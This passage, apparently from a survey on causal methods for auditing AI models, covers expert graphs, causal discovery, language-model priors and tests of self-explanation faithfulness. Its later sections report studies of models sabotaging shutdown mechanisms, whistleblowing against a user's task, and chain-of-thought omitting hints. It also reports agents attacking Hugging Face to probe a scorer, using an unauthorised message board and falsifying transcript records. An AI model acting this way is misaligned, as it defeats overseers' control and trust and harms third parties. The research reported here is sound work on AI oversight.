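The software first checks whether the graph is specific enough to test, by counting how many ways of shuffling its labels imply exactly the same independences as the original. The chain group → schooling → experience has six possible labellings. The original and its reverse imply the same independence, so a third of the labellings would pass whenever the expert's graph did. No data could therefore show, at the 5% level, that a graph this small fits better than random labellings. The paper describes a graph that passes both checks as corroborated but not verified.

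Eulig and colleagues applied the test to three real datasets for which they had an accepted graph:

| Data | Variables | Arrows | Implied independences violated | Share of shuffled graphs doing as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human immune cells | 11 | 19 | 8% | 3.1% |
| Fuel consumption and other car attributes | 6 | 9 | 50% | 3% |
| Delays in a cloud-computing application | 39 | 40 | 22% | 0% |

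All three graphs passed at the 5% level, although the car graph failed half of its independence tests. A rule that allowed violations in at most 5% of tests would have rejected all three.

To see whether the test catches bad graphs, Eulig and colleagues simulated experts with partial knowledge. Some knew all the arrows among a subset of the variables and guessed the rest. Others started from the true graph and removed, reversed or added arrows. On the real datasets, the test on average rejected graphs from experts who knew 80% of the variables or fewer, and graphs where the number of errors was at least half the number of true arrows. On simulated data, at a stricter 1% level, the test reliably rejected graphs only when the number of errors was at least one and a half times the number of true arrows.

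Beating random labels is a modest achievement. On the protein data, graphs from one causal discovery algorithm passed on average even though they had slightly more errors than the accepted graph has arrows. The experts in the study were also all simulated, and real experts may make more systematic mistakes.

The test also conflicts with the advice to include doubtful arrows. Adding arrows helps an auditor avoid missing an influence, but it leaves fewer conditional independences to test against the data. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies none, so this test cannot refute it. Examples are the graph in which group affects schooling and both affect the score, and the full graph that Mazhar and Galhotra built for Adult.

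An expert's time is limited, so it helps to know which arrows matter for the effect being estimated. *Press ECCS to Doubt (Your Causal Graph)* (2024) describes software that selects arrows for a person to check one at a time, to reduce the error in the estimate of one chosen effect. The method relies on the person to answer correctly. In a preliminary evaluation, ten checks selected this way did more than 60% better than ten random ones.

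### Is the true causal model necessary?

In *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026), Amir-Hossein Karimi makes a much larger claim for causal models, arguing that the true structural causal model of a system is both sufficient and necessary for achieving all the aims of explanation. Karimi sorts these aims into six questions. The first two ask what explains the data's distribution and what factors generate the data. The next two ask how the AI model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work. The last two ask why the AI model made a particular decision and why it would have decided differently on another input.

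It is fairly uncontroversial that the true causal model is enough to answer an audit's causal questions. The model determines the distribution of the data and the result of every intervention and counterfactual, so anyone who had it could calculate the answers.

According to the necessity theorem, a causal model with even one wrong equation, or the wrong distribution of noise, must give a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model exactly. The theorem also assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. The conclusion follows directly from these two premises, so most of the dispute is about whether to accept them. Karimi denies that the result is a tautology and calls the true model a normative ideal that researchers approximate but rarely have, like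 the best possible classifier.

This is a reasonable ideal because it gives competing explanation methods a standard of correctness. But the theorem concerns someone who wants perfect answers to all six questions, and an auditor usually wants a good answer to one. Karvonen and Marks measured how a name affects interview decisions by swapping names and rerunning the model. They didn't need a graph of how applicants acquire their schooling or equations for the network. Kusner and colleagues describe randomising names on job applications as an intervention on perceived race, one aspect of the much broader concept of race.

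The name experiment does rely on a causal model, as a defender of the theorem could point out, because the network is one. But the auditor can run the network without being able to write down how it works. Experiments also rest on causal assumptions, for instance that swapping the name changes nothing else that matters, but these are much weaker than assuming a complete and correct model. Karimi accepts that how much causal knowledge is needed depends on the purpose, and that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns or anomalies.

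An auditor needs a graph again when the question is about a change in a person's life. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) studies recourse, which means advising people on what they could do to obtain a different decision. Most of the methods it reviews for making such advice robust change the recorded features directly and use no causal model. In the hiring example, changing the recorded schooling is enough to show that two more units add 1 to the score. But two more years of study might also leave the applicant with less work experience. If the score counted experience too, the auditor would need a causal model of careers to predict the new score.

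## Learning a causal graph of concepts automatically

Causal discovery software can try to infer a causal graph from data when no expert knows the graph, such as how a language model combines the concepts in a résumé. Most methods that researchers have tried on AI models rely on conditional independence, which can also refute an expert's graph. The software tests which variables stop being related when it holds others fixed, then looks for graphs that would produce the same pattern.

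### Why data leave arrows undecided

Suppose B is directly connected to both A and C, and no arrow joins A and C. The two arrows could run in four ways:

| Graph | A and C overall | A and C at a fixed value of B |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | related | independent |
| A ← B ← C | related | independent |
| A ← B → C | related | independent |
| A → B ← C | independent | related |

The graph A → B ← C would fit a firm that interviews most applicants with a good degree or a referral, and few with neither. Degrees and referrals may be unrelated among all applicants, but they are related among those interviewed, because an interviewee without a good degree probably had a referral.

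The other three graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply exactly the same independences. Independence tests therefore cannot tell them apart, however much observational data is available. The difference can still matter to an auditor, because changing A would change C if A → B → C is right but not if A ← B → C is.

*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) describes the standard method, the PC algorithm. PC starts by joining every pair of variables with a line. It deletes a line if the two variables test as independent, either overall or with some of their neighbours held fixed, and it records which neighbours it had to fix. Then, wherever two unjoined variables share a neighbour that it did not need to fix, it draws an arrow from each variable to that neighbour. Finally, it gives any other line a direction if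 the opposite direction would create a loop or another pair of arrows that meet this way.

If we add job offers that depend only on the interview, PC starts with six lines, one between each pair of variables. It deletes the line between degree and referral, which are independent overall. It also deletes the lines from degree and referral to the offer, because both are independent of the offer once the interview is fixed. PC separated degree from referral without fixing the interview, so the arrows from both point at the interview. The last arrow must run from interview to offer, because the reverse would make degree and offer independent overall, and they are not. If the firm's records had left out referrals, PC would have returned degree – interview – offer with no arrows.

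### What the software has to assume

PC needs four assumptions besides the absence of loops. The first is that the independences implied by missing arrows in the true graph actually hold. The second is statistical faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the graph's structure and not from effects that happen to cancel. This is unrelated to how faithfully an explanation matches a model. Averin and colleagues give an example in which X raises Y by α, Y raises Z by β, and X also lowers Z directly by αβ. X then appears unrelated to Z although two causal paths connect them. The two opposing paths in Mazhar and Galhotra's constructed test come close to cancelling in this way.

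The third assumption is that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. The fourth, which Averin and colleagues consider the most fragile in practice, is that the independence tests give correct results. For categorical data, a test sorts the observations into a table with a cell for every combination of values, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables held fixed. When most cells are empty, the test misses real relationships. PC then deletes lines it should keep, and those mistakes can misdirect arrows elsewhere in the graph.

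Other algorithms relax some of these assumptions. FCI (Fast Causal Inference) allows for hidden common causes. It draws X ↔ Y when a hidden cause explains the relationship, and puts a circle at the end of a line when the data do not determine whether an arrowhead belongs there. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (2020) proves that FCI's output remains correct when variables affect each other in loops, given modified versions of the first two assumptions. Forré and Mooij (2018), in *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models with Cycles*, also allow loops and hidden causes. They believe non-linear systems generally satisfy the modified faithfulness assumption, but leave the proof to future work. All these algorithms still require the tests to give correct results.

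### Discovery over labelled features

In *Explaining The Behavior Of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms With Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) applied causal discovery to an AI model's predictions. They took a set of inputs labelled with features that people can understand, added the model's prediction for each input, and ran FCI on the resulting table. The only causal knowledge they imposed was that the prediction does not cause the features. An auditor could do the same with no access to the model beyond a record of its predictions.

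Sani and colleagues first tried the method on 5,000 artificial images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made a target response more likely. Circles also made rectangles more likely, so rectangles were correlated with the response but didn't affect it. A neural network learned to predict the response with 81% accuracy. The researchers then left circles out of the feature list, as a real auditor might. FCI correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the predictions and attributed the correlation between rectangles and the predictions to a hidden common cause.

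The result on photographs of birds was much less informative. The network sorted birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy, and the features were 26 attributes such as size and wing colour. Sani and colleagues ran FCI on 40 resampled versions of the data and counted how often each attribute came out as a possible cause. Size was a possible cause in 82.5% of runs, bill length and bill shape each in 62.5%, and eye colour in 57.5%. The other 22 attributes all scored exactly 52.5%, so the method barely distinguished among them. "Possible cause" is also a weak finding, because a hidden common cause could still explain the whole relationship.

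People did a lot of the work here. They had labelled the photographs with 312 attributes, which Sani and colleagues merged into 26, grouping similar colours. Someone also has to remove features that determine one another, because most causal discovery algorithms fail on them. Sani and colleagues concede that choosing the features may require human judgement.

### Growing a dataset from counterfactual texts

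Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues use the language model under audit to do most of that work. Their procedure for graphing how the model reads a text has four steps.

1. The model classifies every text. Its predictions replace the dataset's own labels, even where they are wrong, because the graph should describe the model.

2. The model reads small batches of texts from each predicted class and proposes concepts that distinguish the classes. It then labels every text with the set of classes that each concept supports. In one patient's description, for example, a headache might support migraine and sinusitis but not influenza. With three classes there are eight possible labels, including "absent" and "supports all three equally". The software keeps a concept only if more than a third of the texts (or half, when there are two classes) have one of the other six labels (or two). At most five concepts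 survive.

3. The model writes new texts to fill in missing combinations. Five concepts with eight labels each allow 32,768 combinations, and the medical dataset has only 1,448 texts. Each original text therefore starts a chain of 11 rounds, and in each round the software goes through the concepts in turn. It picks a class at random and asks the model to make the concept support that class, or to stop it doing so if it already does. For example, "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" might become "I feel a strong headache since this morning", so that light sensitivity no longer points to migraine. The model labels the rewritten text, and the software accepts it if the target label changed as requested and no more than one or two other concepts changed. A rejected text goes back to the model with the reason, up to five times. An accepted one becomes the starting point for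 the next edit, so one original can yield 55 new texts.

4. An algorithm that Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues call σ-CG, after Forré and Mooij's name for a type of graph that may contain loops, infers the arrows from the labels and predictions. They chose it because it handles categorical data and because they could not rule out that concepts affect one another in both directions. They also impose three rules: nothing affects the text, the prediction affects nothing, and the text affects the prediction only through the concepts.

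The study covered Google's Gemini 2 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, all from 2025 or earlier. The three tasks were to diagnose the synthetic patients from LIBERTy, classify 2,096 film reviews as positive or negative, and choose the better of two answers to a question from Reddit. The third task needed a separate graph for each of its 76 questions, each built from a single pair of answers, because the criteria for a good answer depend on the question. The whole procedure cost about $540 for Gemini and under $5 of computing for each of the other two models.

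On the medical texts, all three models proposed fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity, and two also proposed fatigue. These match symptoms in the causal graph behind the dataset, but the models drew different causal arrows. On film reviews, enjoyment was the only concept all three named.

### Testing the discovered graphs

Nobody knows the true graph of how these models read a text, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested whether the discovered graphs predict well. For each variable, they trained a simple statistical model to predict it from its direct causes in the graph. They compared the accuracy with that of every set of concepts that left out at least one of those causes. The figures for the models' final predictions were:

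| Model and task | Direct causes in the graph | Average rival set | Direct causes among the top three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, diagnosis | 0.67 | 0.61 | 100% |
| gpt-oss, diagnosis | 0.67 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Qwen, diagnosis | 0.63 | 0.56 | 50% |
| Gemini, film reviews | 0.80 | 0.77 | 80% |
| gpt-oss, film reviews | 0.84 | 0.78 | 100% |
| Qwen, film reviews | 0.80 | 0.75 | 80% |
| Gemini, judging answers | 0.79 | 0.74 | 57.5% |
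| gpt-oss, judging answers | 0.83 | 0.78 | 53% |
| Qwen, judging answers | 0.64 | 0.62 | 64.4% |

Beating the average rival is easy, because many rival sets contain only one or two concepts. A graph with an arrow from every concept to the prediction would be compared only with smaller sets and would probably beat their average. The last column is a harder test, since a random set would reach the top three about 12% of the time. The graphs reached it much more often, so they pick out concepts that carry information about the prediction.

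The same test is a poor way to check the arrows between concepts, because the best predictors of a variable include its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. If fever affects fatigue and nothing affects fever, the correct graph gives fever no causes to predict it from, and a graph with the arrow backwards would score better. The discovered graphs also beat the average rival on concepts in every setting, but this is weak evidence of which way the arrows run. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have not verified longer causal chains.

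Their stability result applies only to graphs learned from one fixed set of concepts. They built a consensus graph at successive stages of the text generation, keeping the arrows that appeared in at least half of ten runs on random subsets. As the same chains produced more texts, the consensus eventually stopped changing for Gemini and Qwen, while small differences remained for gpt-oss. But they extracted the concepts only once, and grouping the texts into different batches might have produced different concepts.

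The rule that concepts carry the text's whole effect on the prediction is an assumption, and the results give reasons to doubt it. On the diagnosis task, the direct causes predicted the model's answer only about two thirds of the time. Missing concepts, unreliable labels or the simplicity of the statistical model could explain the rest. Chance probably doesn't, because the classifier ran in a setting meant to make it deterministic. On the judging task the assumption clearly fails, since swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict in over 30% of cases. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues presented each pair in both orders to balance this out, but the graph doesn't include order as a cause.

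Letting the audited model label its own texts makes sense, because an outside annotator would read them differently. But each label already contains a judgement about the diagnosis. Suppose a model forms an overall impression of influenza and then labels fever, fatigue and congestion as supporting influenza. The impression would be a hidden common cause of the labels and the prediction, but the graph might show three symptoms causing a diagnosis. The graph also couldn't show the prediction influencing the labels, because the rules forbid arrows out of the prediction. For film reviews, concepts such as "enjoyment" and "overall quality" nearly restate the verdict.

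The generated texts also introduce problems. The acceptance rule discards edits in which many concepts change together, which might be the cases where one concept strongly affects the others. Successive texts in a chain are also partial copies of one another, whereas standard independence tests assume independent observations. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues found that adding the generated texts improved prediction, but they measured this on test texts that they had expanded by the same procedure.

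The chains would allow a more direct test, because each accepted edit changes one concept and leaves most of the others alone. An auditor could compare the model's predictions before and after each edit. If a graph has no path from fatigue to the diagnosis, edits to fatigue alone should leave the diagnosis unchanged. In *Are our DAGs correct?*, a lecture on evaluating causal discovery, Wahl (2025) suggests further checks for users who have no true graph. They can rerun the software on subsets of the variables and see whether the results agree, or check whether the final graph contradicts the independence tests that produced it. Many contradictions, even in the most consistent graph available, suggest that the assumptions are wrong.

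Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues describe the method as fully automated, and nobody has to draw arrows or label texts. But people still write the prompts and choose the task, its classes, the maximum number of concepts, the tolerance for side effects and the three rules about arrows. The medical prompts ask specifically for symptoms, so the graph would omit a patient's age or writing style even if a model reacted to them.

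### Experts who correct a discovered graph

Software can also produce a first draft for an expert to correct. Russo and Toni (2022), in *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks*, let experts object to a graph that the software reads from a neural network's own weights. Their network learns to predict every input feature from the others, as well as the target. The strength of the arrow from feature i to feature k is

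w(i, k) = √(sum of the squared weights from i into the part of the network that predicts k)

The software draws the arrow if w(i, k) is larger than w(k, i) and above a threshold that an expert can adjust. The expert then crosses out arrows that make no causal sense, and the software sets the corresponding weights to zero and resumes training. This process repeats until the expert has no more objections.

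This changes the model as well as the graph. If an expert removes an arrow from sex to the interview decision, the retrained network no longer uses sex directly. That may be a useful repair, but the expert's correction is not evidence about what the original network did. Sex could still affect the decision indirectly, because Russo and Toni block only direct connections. The method also requires a purpose-built network that the auditor can retrain, which rules out most commercial models.

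### Language models as substitute experts

Experts' time is expensive, so several groups have asked language models for causal knowledge instead. Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, combined three language models' answers with the results of three discovery algorithms on 26 published causal networks. These networks describe subjects from medical diagnosis to crop yields, not AI models. For each pair of variables, the software averaged the language models' and the algorithms' degrees of support for each possible relationship (an arrow in either direction, an undirected line or no connection), giving both sources equal weight.

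The discovery algorithms found 80% of the true connections and the language models found 60%. But of the connections each had found, the language models got the direction right 96% of the time and the algorithms 77%. This is roughly what we would expect from Markov equivalence, since independence tests leave the direction of some arrows open and knowledge of the subject can settle it. The average F1 score, which rewards finding true arrows and penalises false ones, was 0.66 for the algorithms, 0.57 for the language models and 0.76 for the combination. The combination beat the better of the two on 22 of the 26 networks.

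A language model might have memorised these networks from published papers. Kitson and Constantinou therefore disguised the names, so that the variable "asia" in a well-known diagnostic network became "endemic_travel". However, another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the disguises and descriptions after reading each network's definition, so the descriptions could have revealed some of the answers. Kitson and Constantinou later had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how recognisable each network was and how much its description revealed about the arrows. Neither rating was clearly related to how much the combination helped on a network, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.18.

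That is reassuring but not conclusive. With 26 networks, a correlation would need to reach about 0.39 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the check could easily have missed a moderate effect. It would also miss leakage that helped equally on all the networks. Kitson and Constantinou say they cannot rule out recognition. They also note that their synthetic data are clean and have no hidden common causes, which probably makes the discovery algorithms look better than they would on real data.

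Even if the 96% figure is right, it would not carry over to a graph of how a model reads text. A language model may well correctly state that influenza causes fever, but that is not evidence of whether Qwen's perception of fever affects its diagnosis. Language models also tend to draw direct arrows between variables that are only indirectly related. Of the false arrows they proposed in Kitson and Constantinou's study, 31% joined variables linked only through an intermediate variable, and 30% joined variables that only shared a cause.

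An auditor who uses such a graph needs to know which arrows rest on data and which on a language model's judgement. *GENESIS* (Thorat, Kolla and colleagues, 2026) records this for every arrow. A language model proposes patterns of three variables, such as A → B → C, and the software scores them against the data. If the evidence for an arrow is weak or conflicting, the software checks whether the data and the language model both indicate that the two variables are close neighbours in the graph. If they don't, a second language model decides. In tests with 1,000 rows of data on five small networks, the second model settled 22% of the arrows in one network, 12% in another and none in the other three.

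People still describe the variables and set the weights and thresholds that determine when the evidence counts as weak. An auditor can use the record to choose which arrows to question first, though a traceable arrow can still be wrong. The record also covers only the arrows in the final graph. Thorat and colleagues consider only connections that appear in the language model's proposed patterns, so the data cannot add an arrow that the model never proposed.

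## Testing the reasons a model gives and the motives investigators infer

An auditor can also ask a language model to explain its own answer, then test the explanation like any other causal claim. If the model says it rejected an applicant because their experience was out of date, the auditor can change the application to show recent experience and run the model again. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, propose checks of this kind that need no access to the model's internals. For example, an auditor might have a model edit a film review until it counts as negative, then ask the same model in a new conversation whether the edited review is negative. Whether explanations passed such checks depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation, and Madsen and colleagues advise against trusting self-explanations in general.

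An explanation can also cite a real cause and omit a bigger one. *Walk the Talk?* edits the input to measure which concepts most affect an answer, then compares them with the concepts the explanation mentions. In the earlier example of three job applicants, applicant C gained more from a change of sex (0.20) than from ten years' experience (0.15). An explanation of C's score that cited only experience would fail this comparison. The method is meant to show which concepts the explanations leave out and how often.

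### Hinted questions

The hinted-question test plants a cause, so that the auditor knows what the explanation should mention. The auditor asks a multiple-choice question with and without a cue that points to a wrong answer, X, and measures how much the cue changes the answers:

flip rate = P(answer = X | cue) − P(answer = X | no cue)

The auditor then checks whether the model's explanation mentions the cue.

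Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, ran this test on 2,116 questions with the cue "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." The prompt then presented X as the model's answer and asked why it had chosen X. The results for three small models were:

| Model | Flip rate (percentage points) | Explanations that mention the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75% |
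| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% |

Even Qwen3-8B's figure overstates how often it mentioned a cue it followed. It mentioned the cue in 16.7% of cases where it resisted the cue, but in only 3.1% of cases where it followed it.

Not every omission is a fault. The models chose X about 22% of the time without the cue, so roughly a quarter of the answers that matched the cue would probably have been the same anyway. Eftekharizadeh also cut the explanations off at 48 tokens (words or parts of words), which ended a few just before the model would have named the expert.

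Eftekharizadeh borrowed the planted cue from a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who found that models' step-by-step reasoning could systematically omit a feature that had driven the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended this work to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. These models acknowledged the hints they had used in only a minority of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another study in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though that study tested only hints that invite a model to agree with someone. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also finds that reasoning models are more faithful, but not entirely so. Signs of unfaithful reasoning can also appear without a planted cue. For example, a model might argue that river A is longer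 than river B, then argue that B is longer than A when asked the reverse question.

Models' explanations seem to mention plain changes of fact much more readily than hidden cues. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), a study of decisions about whether to halt a deployment, 97% to 100% of the models' rationales mentioned the removal of a cost. A low score on hidden cues therefore doesn't mean that a model's explanations are equally unreliable about everything. But a true reason can still be too vague to be useful. At the first stage of these decisions, at least 92% of the rationales appealed to expected value, so that label did little to distinguish one decision from another.

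### Why a readable cue is weak evidence

When an explanation omits a cue that changed the answer, the model may have built a plausible story from the answer alone. Alternatively, the cue may have influenced the explanation without appearing in it. The text looks the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh examined the network's activations. The paper distinguishes three properties, each stronger than the one before:

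- **Presence:** the activations during the explanation reveal which option the cue named.
- **Sensitivity:** changing the activations at some location changes the explanation, whatever those activations represent.
- **Causal access:** replacing the information about one cue with information about another moves the explanation towards what the model would write under the other cue, and does so more than a matched edit that carries no information about the cue.

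Only causal access would show that the explanation depends on the cue. Presence is easy to achieve because the cue is still in the text the model reads while explaining itself.

Eftekharizadeh measures an edit's effect, Δ, by how far it shifts the probabilities of the explanation's next word. A value of 1 means that the edit shifts them as far as actually changing the cue would. The evidence for causal access is the excess over a control:

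specificity = Δ(edit) − Δ(control)

Three common methods for showing that a network relies on a piece of information each produced a promising result, and each needed a different control.

One method looks for a small set of components that carries most of the cue's effect. Some components matter for producing any fluent text, so the control was a random set of the same kinds of components from the same layers. The best components recovered 1.85 times as much of the effect as the random ones, below the threshold of 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance.

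The second method, activation patching, copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This changed the explanation measure by 0.194. But activations from a run with a different cue changed it by 0.189, so almost all of the change came from inserting outside activations, regardless of the cue. In a version that also matched text lengths, the difference was −0.0017, which is indistinguishable from zero.

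Eftekharizadeh's main method was to fit a direction in the activations that predicts which option the cue named. Its predictions had an R² between 0.94 and 0.97 (1 is perfect) on questions held back from the fitting. Eftekharizadeh then erased the activations' component along this direction, or replaced it with its value under another cue. The controls were a random direction with the same statistical shape as the activations, and a direction fitted in the same way after scrambling the cue labels.

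In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0028, the largest in the study and clearly larger than the random direction's. However, the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of this effect, when the rule required less than half. Most of the effect therefore came from the fitting procedure, which an auditor using only the random control would have missed. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the cue direction had no detectable effect, and in Qwen3-8B its effect was about 0.01% of the effect of changing the cue.

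Eftekharizadeh later added a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, which did pass the test when the edit replaced the cue information. But this edit changed the activations roughly three times as much as the scrambled control and twelve times as much as the random one, so its size could explain the result. The cue was almost equally readable in Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B (R² of 0.94 and 0.96), yet it changed the 1B model's answers less than half as often, so readability is a poor guide to how much a cue influences a model's answers.

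These results don't show that the explanations ignore the cue, because each edit along a direction affected only one position and left the cue's words in the text, where the model could read them again. A positive result would also have been ambiguous, because changing the cue from X to another option makes it disagree with the answer the model has to explain. An effect might reflect that disagreement rather than the option named.

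Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, study how an unacknowledged suggestion influences the chain of thought itself. They train a module to edit the model's activations so that the model responds as if the prompt had been different. They use the edits to form hypotheses about which locations matter, then test these hypotheses by activation patching.

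### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

Investigators also infer motives for the behaviour of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so they could finish a set of maths problems. The sabotage could reflect a drive to survive, an attempt to finish the job, or confusion about which instruction to follow.

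In July 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested these explanations in a similar scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to keep requesting maths problems and submit all the answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the machine down. The paper counted the model as complying only if it made that request immediately.

It did so in 7% of 1,000 runs, and in 84% when the prompt had said in advance that it must allow a shutdown. In the remaining runs, the model's reasoning was about completing the task or saving its progress. The team then changed the scenario in ways that should affect the three motives differently:

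| Change | If the model values survival | If it wants to finish the task | If it is unsure which instruction comes first | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt gives shutdown priority over everything else | Resistance may continue | Resistance stops if the instruction outweighs the task | Resistance stops | 100% |
| The prompt also says the model will be wiped and replaced | Resistance grows | No further change | No further change | 100% |
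| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | Resistance may continue | Resistance stops | Resistance stops | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs, so the true rate of non-compliance under that exact prompt is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the same three changes, in 500 runs each.

These results count heavily against a strong survival drive, though a weak one could still give way to a clear instruction. They are much less useful for distinguishing a drive to finish the task from confusion about priorities, because both explanations predict full compliance in all three rows. The difference matters for safety because clearer wording would fix confusion, but a model that resists shutdown to finish its task might do so again whenever its instructions don't forbid it.

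The clarified prompt also made two changes at once, giving shutdown priority and telling Gemini to keep requesting problems. The second instruction addressed cases where Gemini had stopped issuing commands because it treated that as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the original "resistance" was therefore a mistaken way of complying.

Other wordings worked less well. Palisade's follow-up, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, reports that clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but often did not eliminate it. In the strongest wording, allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own scenario and found them less effective than the ones it had written.

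Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user. That is hard to explain if the models were simply following whichever instruction had priority.

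Gemini may also have treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle. It considered this possibility in its reasoning in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply, and in 89% of such runs when the prompt had warned it in advance. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* cautions that if a test contains conflicting directives or other nudges, investigators will often find those instead of the model's motives.

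### Motives that act together

In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson investigate a case with several plausible motives. They asked Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights, to improve an email seeking investment for a company. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email. The model never did this when the review contained nothing worrying.

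Aditya and Gerson read the model's reasoning to find possible motives, then removed the material relevant to each. Removing the ethical content cut the rate from 65% to 35%. Removing the material on legal concerns, investor protection or risk changed it by about 10 points in each case, and removing the material on the company's own interests barely changed it. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several of these together.

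Testing one motive at a time can miss motives that substitute for each other. If an ethical objection and a legal worry would each be enough for the model to speak up, removing only one changes nothing, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Aditya and Gerson found a similar effect when they moved the surveillance from Myanmar to Sweden. The move made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate once they had removed several other motives.

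How often the model disclosed its concerns also depended on the recipient: it did so in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. A model motivated only by ethics should have disclosed them to a regulator at least as often as to the board, because a regulator could act on the information. Aditya and Gerson therefore conclude that the recipient's financial stake also played a part.

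The model's own explanations would have been a poor guide to these effects. It endorsed many motives at once, and ethics was not the one it cited most often, although removing the ethical content had the largest effect. That effect is hard to attribute to ethics alone, because a review without the ethical content is also less alarming to an investor.

### Inferring a motive from records

Investigators of a real incident may have only its records as evidence. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test required each agent to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked,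 although an obvious explanation for the attack is that they wanted to steal the answers.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. Three findings support METR's conclusion:

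- The agents already had a way to produce the flag for any of their tasks, so they didn't need to steal one.
- They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, but a false belief can still explain what the agents did.
- Their reasoning and messages expressed the hope that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. Many of them were confident that their own task was impossible, so they had little interest in legitimate solutions.

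The first finding is the most persuasive because it doesn't rely on the agents' account of their motives. Activity also declined after the attack revealed nothing useful about the scorer, but this is weak evidence because a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for unknown reasons.

The agents also had different motives. One agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might control the programs it had to exploit. Many others joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. METR's conclusion describes the main purpose of the attack, but any one agent may have had a different reason for taking part.

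It is harder to judge how much weight to give the agents' written reasoning. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions, though these falsifications all appeared to be small tests. The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning and seemed to assume that the scorer would not read it, so they are less likely to have written it for show. But tests with hinted questions show that a model's reasoning can leave out a cause even when the model has no one to deceive.

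METR could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was misleading. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, though METR states that the report discloses any redaction important to its conclusions.

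If METR is right about the motive, agents that knew the scorer checked only the flag would have carried out a much smaller attack, or none at all. Repeating the exercise in a sealed environment, with that rule stated in the prompt, would test this directly. METR couldn't do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

The records might still help show what led agents to cheat. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible, and agents did not choose their tasks, so comparing agents given possible tasks with those given impossible ones would come close to an experiment. But the message board undermines this comparison, because an agent with a solvable task could have picked up its aims from other agents.

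Even a well-supported motive would not explain how the agents acquired it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation should also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months.

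## Testing claims by changing the network's internals

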